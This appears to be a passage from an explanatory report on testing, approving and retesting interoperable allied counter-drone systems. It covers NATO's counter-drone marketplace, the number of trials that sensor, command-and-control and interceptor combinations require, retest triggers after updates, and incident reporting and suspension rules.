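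Exchanging models could help allies respond to a new threat within hours. But a model that Ally C trained on its own camera may do worse on Ally A's if that camera has a different lens or flies higher, so Ally A would have to test the model again on its own aircraft. Retraining in flight is harder to reconcile with approval, because the drone lands with different software than it took off with. For surveillance, the allies might accept that and check the results afterwards, but a model that supplies targets to a weapon should not change between tests.

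### The marketplace as an incentive

NATO (2026) opened its own counter-drone marketplace on 5 November. Allies can buy any of 16 solutions from five companies without a further tender, under 18-month contracts, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026).

A marketplace gives manufacturers a commercial reason to follow a standard that no government has promised to implement. The strength of that reason depends on the entry rules. In its 2025 call for suppliers, NCIA named SAPIENT only as an example, and only for systems mounted on moving vehicles, one of three categories. Interoperability was one of six selection areas, which also included price and delivery. A company could reasonably conclude that SAPIENT would improve its chances but wasn't essential. The planned American rule is stricter because it would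 require compliance with common data standards.

The summary of requirements in NATO's call also listed "high automation" for vehicle crews but included nothing on human approval or stopping an attack. The full invitation to bid may have covered both. If it did not, NATO could easily add them in a later round, because NCIA planned to repeat the competition every year.

*Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes four reference scenarios for the marketplace. The one that fits the airfield is the protection of an area up to 3 kilometres across, such as an airbase. But Ally C's radar detects drones at 15 kilometres, and Ally A's drone attacks them up to 5 kilometres away. A buyer would need to know the distances at which the testers detected and stopped drones, and whether any friendly aircraft were flying during the tests.

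Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool for nations* (2026) reports that NATO also plans "innovation badges" for systems that complete standard tests, with a test campaign about every six weeks. Under the plan, companies that change a system will be able to retest it for a new badge, but it is less clear whether they will have to. Unless a badge names the software version and lapses when that version changes, an ally could buy a drone in November based on a test that an older version passed in May.

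Buying a complete package from one company avoids having to test many combinations, because the company can test its own radar, software and interceptor together. The British guidance on SAPIENT acknowledges this advantage, although the standard exists to let customers mix suppliers. The advantage ends when the customer replaces the radar with a better one.

### 72,000 trials

Suppose the airfield's defences grow to six types of sensor, five command-and-control systems and eight types of effector. A working chain needs one of each:

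*6 × 5 × 8 = 240 combinations*

If the allies want the same evidence for each combination as for the stop function (95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%), they need about 300 independent, representative trials of each combination without a failure.

*240 × 300 = 72,000 trials*

A test range running one trial every ten minutes, 12 hours a day, would need 1,000 days to complete 72,000 trials. NATO has set aside 3.1 million euros for further tests of the systems in its marketplace. That would be about 43 euros per trial, probably less than the cost of the target drone.

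An update reopens every combination that includes the updated product.

| Updated product | Combinations to retest | Trials | Days at one range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5 × 8 = 40 | 12,000 | 167 |
| One command-and-control system | 6 × 8 = 48 | 14,400 | 200 |
| One effector | 6 × 5 = 30 | 9,000 | 125 |
| All 19 products, one after another | 720 | 216,000 | 3,000 |

If each manufacturer issued only one update a year, the test range would fall more than seven years further behind every year. Drone tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025, according to Claudio Palestini, the NATO official in charge of adopting new technology, as quoted by Defense News. By the time the allies finished testing their defences against one kind of attack, it would no longer be in use.

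Even a count of 240 combinations is too low if several sensors work together, as the radar and the camera do at the airfield. Six sensors can form 63 groups of one or more, which raises the count to 2,520.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good combinations. If every combination failed once in 1,000 attempts on average, each would have a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so about 62 of the 240 would fail the test. If every combination failed once in 100 attempts, about 12 would still pass by luck. Allowing one failure in 473 trials would reject fewer good combinations but require over 50% more trials.

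### Reducing the load

The simplest way to reduce testing is to approve fewer combinations. If the airfield commander chooses two sensors, one command-and-control system and three effectors, there are six combinations, which require 1,800 trials over 25 days. But this leaves the commander with less flexibility. If the only approved command-and-control system fails, the defenders have no tested replacement, much like the Ukrainian gunners who had shells and charges that nobody had fired together. All six combinations would also need renewed approval after every update to that system. Approving a second command-and-control system would double the initial work, but it could stay on an approved version while the first was tested.

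Testers can also test every pair of products together without trying every group of three. Six sensors and eight effectors form 48 pairs. If the testers spread the five command-and-control systems evenly across those pairs, each system will also be tested with every sensor and every effector. This takes 14,400 trials instead of 72,000. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that one or two interacting factors triggered most of the failures they studied in ordinary software, although a few failures required as many as six. Testing by pairs would miss a fault that appears only when a particular radar, command-and-control system and interceptor work together.

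Testing at the interfaces takes even fewer trials. Each of the 19 products goes through 300 trials with an agreed reference system, for a total of 5,700. NATO uses much the same idea for rifle cartridges. This method is good at catching faults that belong to one product, such as an interceptor that ignores stop orders, but poor at catching disagreements between two real products, because both may work properly with the reference system. Ally A's and Ally C's products could each pass such a test even though the two allies mean different things by "hostile".

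| Approach | Trials | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 72,000 | Faults that need several sensors at once |
| Every pair of products | 14,400 | Faults that need three particular products |
| Each product with a reference system | 5,700 | Disagreements between two real products |
| Six chosen combinations | 1,800 | Anything in the other 234 |

Simulation makes it practical to run the largest numbers of trials. If each trial takes five minutes, 100 computers could run all 72,000 in two and a half days. But the same mistake can affect every simulated trial. If the simulated helicopter has too strong a radar echo, the radar will identify it correctly 300 times out of 300 because of that error. The allies should use simulation to look for unusual failures, such as a lost message at the moment of handover, and then recreate the worst cases with real equipment. A simulated failure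 is often more informative than a success because engineers can look for its cause.

Allies can also divide the trials and share the results. A combination still needs the same number of trials, but three countries that split them equally will each run a third. They can pool their results only if they used the same versions and settings and agreed beforehand on what counted as a failure. If Ally A records a stop that took 3 seconds as a failure and Ally C records it as a success, their combined total is meaningless. Each should therefore share its record of every trial, so that the others can recount the results by their own rules.

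A sensible plan for the airfield would combine these methods. The allies would run simulations first and drop any combination that failed for a credible reason. On the range, they could give six preferred combinations the full 300 trials each. They could give the 48 combinations that cover every pair 59 trials each, and use those that passed as reserves in sectors closed to crewed aircraft. The total is 4,632 trials, which would take about nine weeks at one range or three weeks at three.

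### When to test again

Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen does not require repeating 1,800 trials, but the manufacturer should not be the only judge of which changes are minor. Ally B's supplier might describe an update as a new screen layout. If that layout moves the helicopter warning to a second page, the officer will miss the warning more often, even though the software's recommendations are unchanged.

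Replaying recorded data is an inexpensive first check on an update. Suppose the allies have stored 10,000 sets of radar returns and run them through both the old and the new version. If all the results match, they can be 95% confident that the two versions differ in fewer than 0.03% of such cases. If 12 results differ, people can examine all 12. If the new version would have sent the interceptor somewhere else, the replay can't show what would have followed, because the recording contains only what happened the first time. The allies can use the replay results to decide what to test in live trials.

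The allies could agree on triggers such as these.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A security fix that should not affect behaviour | Recorded data, then a short live test of connections and stop orders |
| A setting that affects attacks | Recommendations and the officer's decisions, in every approved combination |
| A retrained model or new target library | The full trials for every approved combination that uses it |
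| A new edition of the message standard | Connections, refusals, stop orders and lost links |
| A replacement sensor, program or effector | Every approved combination that will include it |
| A new enemy tactic, or the first snow | New recordings and flights under those conditions |
| A year without any of these | A small sample, to find worn parts and changes that nobody reported |

The first row assumes that the supplier delivers security fixes separately from other updates. A buyer has to get this into the contract, along with the right to refuse the other updates. If a fix is urgent, the commander could install it immediately and restrict the system until the tests are complete, for example by requiring a camera image before every attack. The restriction needs an end date, or people will forget that it was temporary.

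### Incident reports and suspension

Tests can't find every fault, so the allies also need to learn from daily use. They should report near misses as well as accidents. If Ally B's software recommends an attack on the medical helicopter and the officer refuses, nobody is hurt and the safeguards have worked. But a more tired or rushed officer may approve the same attack. If the allies reported only accidents, they wouldn't learn of the error until an officer failed to catch it.

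The allies should also report events such as a stop order that took effect late, a drone that accepted commands from two stations, or an unannounced version change. The first report should reach all the allies within an hour and needs to cover only what happened, which versions were running and whether it could happen again. System owners should preserve their logs at once, because a routine restart can erase them. A fuller account can follow within a week. The allies also need to know how often they used the system, since three wrong labels in 30 helicopter flights warrant a very different response from three in 3,000.

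A single failure doesn't prove that the tests were wrong. A system that fails once in 100 attempts could pass its 300 trials by luck and would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in its first 20 real attacks. But the allies shouldn't wait for enough failures to draw a statistical conclusion when each one could kill a helicopter crew. They should decide whether to suspend a system based on how much harm another failure would do, and use the statistics later to judge whether to return it to service.

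Each ally should be able to withdraw its own equipment at any time, and the airfield commander should be able to disconnect anything. But switching off the radar during an attack could be worse than the fault, so the allies should agree on reduced modes beforehand. If the radar has mislabelled a helicopter, Ally B's software can treat all its "hostile" labels as "unknown" until a camera confirms them. If a drone has failed to obey a stop order, the allies can keep it on the ground whenever a crewed aircraft is nearby. Other bases with the same version also need to be told about the fault, even if they belong to a country that took no part in the tests.

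Before lifting a suspension, the allies need to find the cause, correct it and run new trials of the function that failed. If engineers can't find the cause, the commander might keep the reduced mode in place indefinitely, which is worse than a repair but safer than assuming the fault has gone away. Each nation's responsible official should decide separately whether to accept the new evidence. If Ally B and Ally C accept it and Ally A does not, B and C can reconnect their systems without Ally A's drone, as long as somebody has tested the remaining combination.
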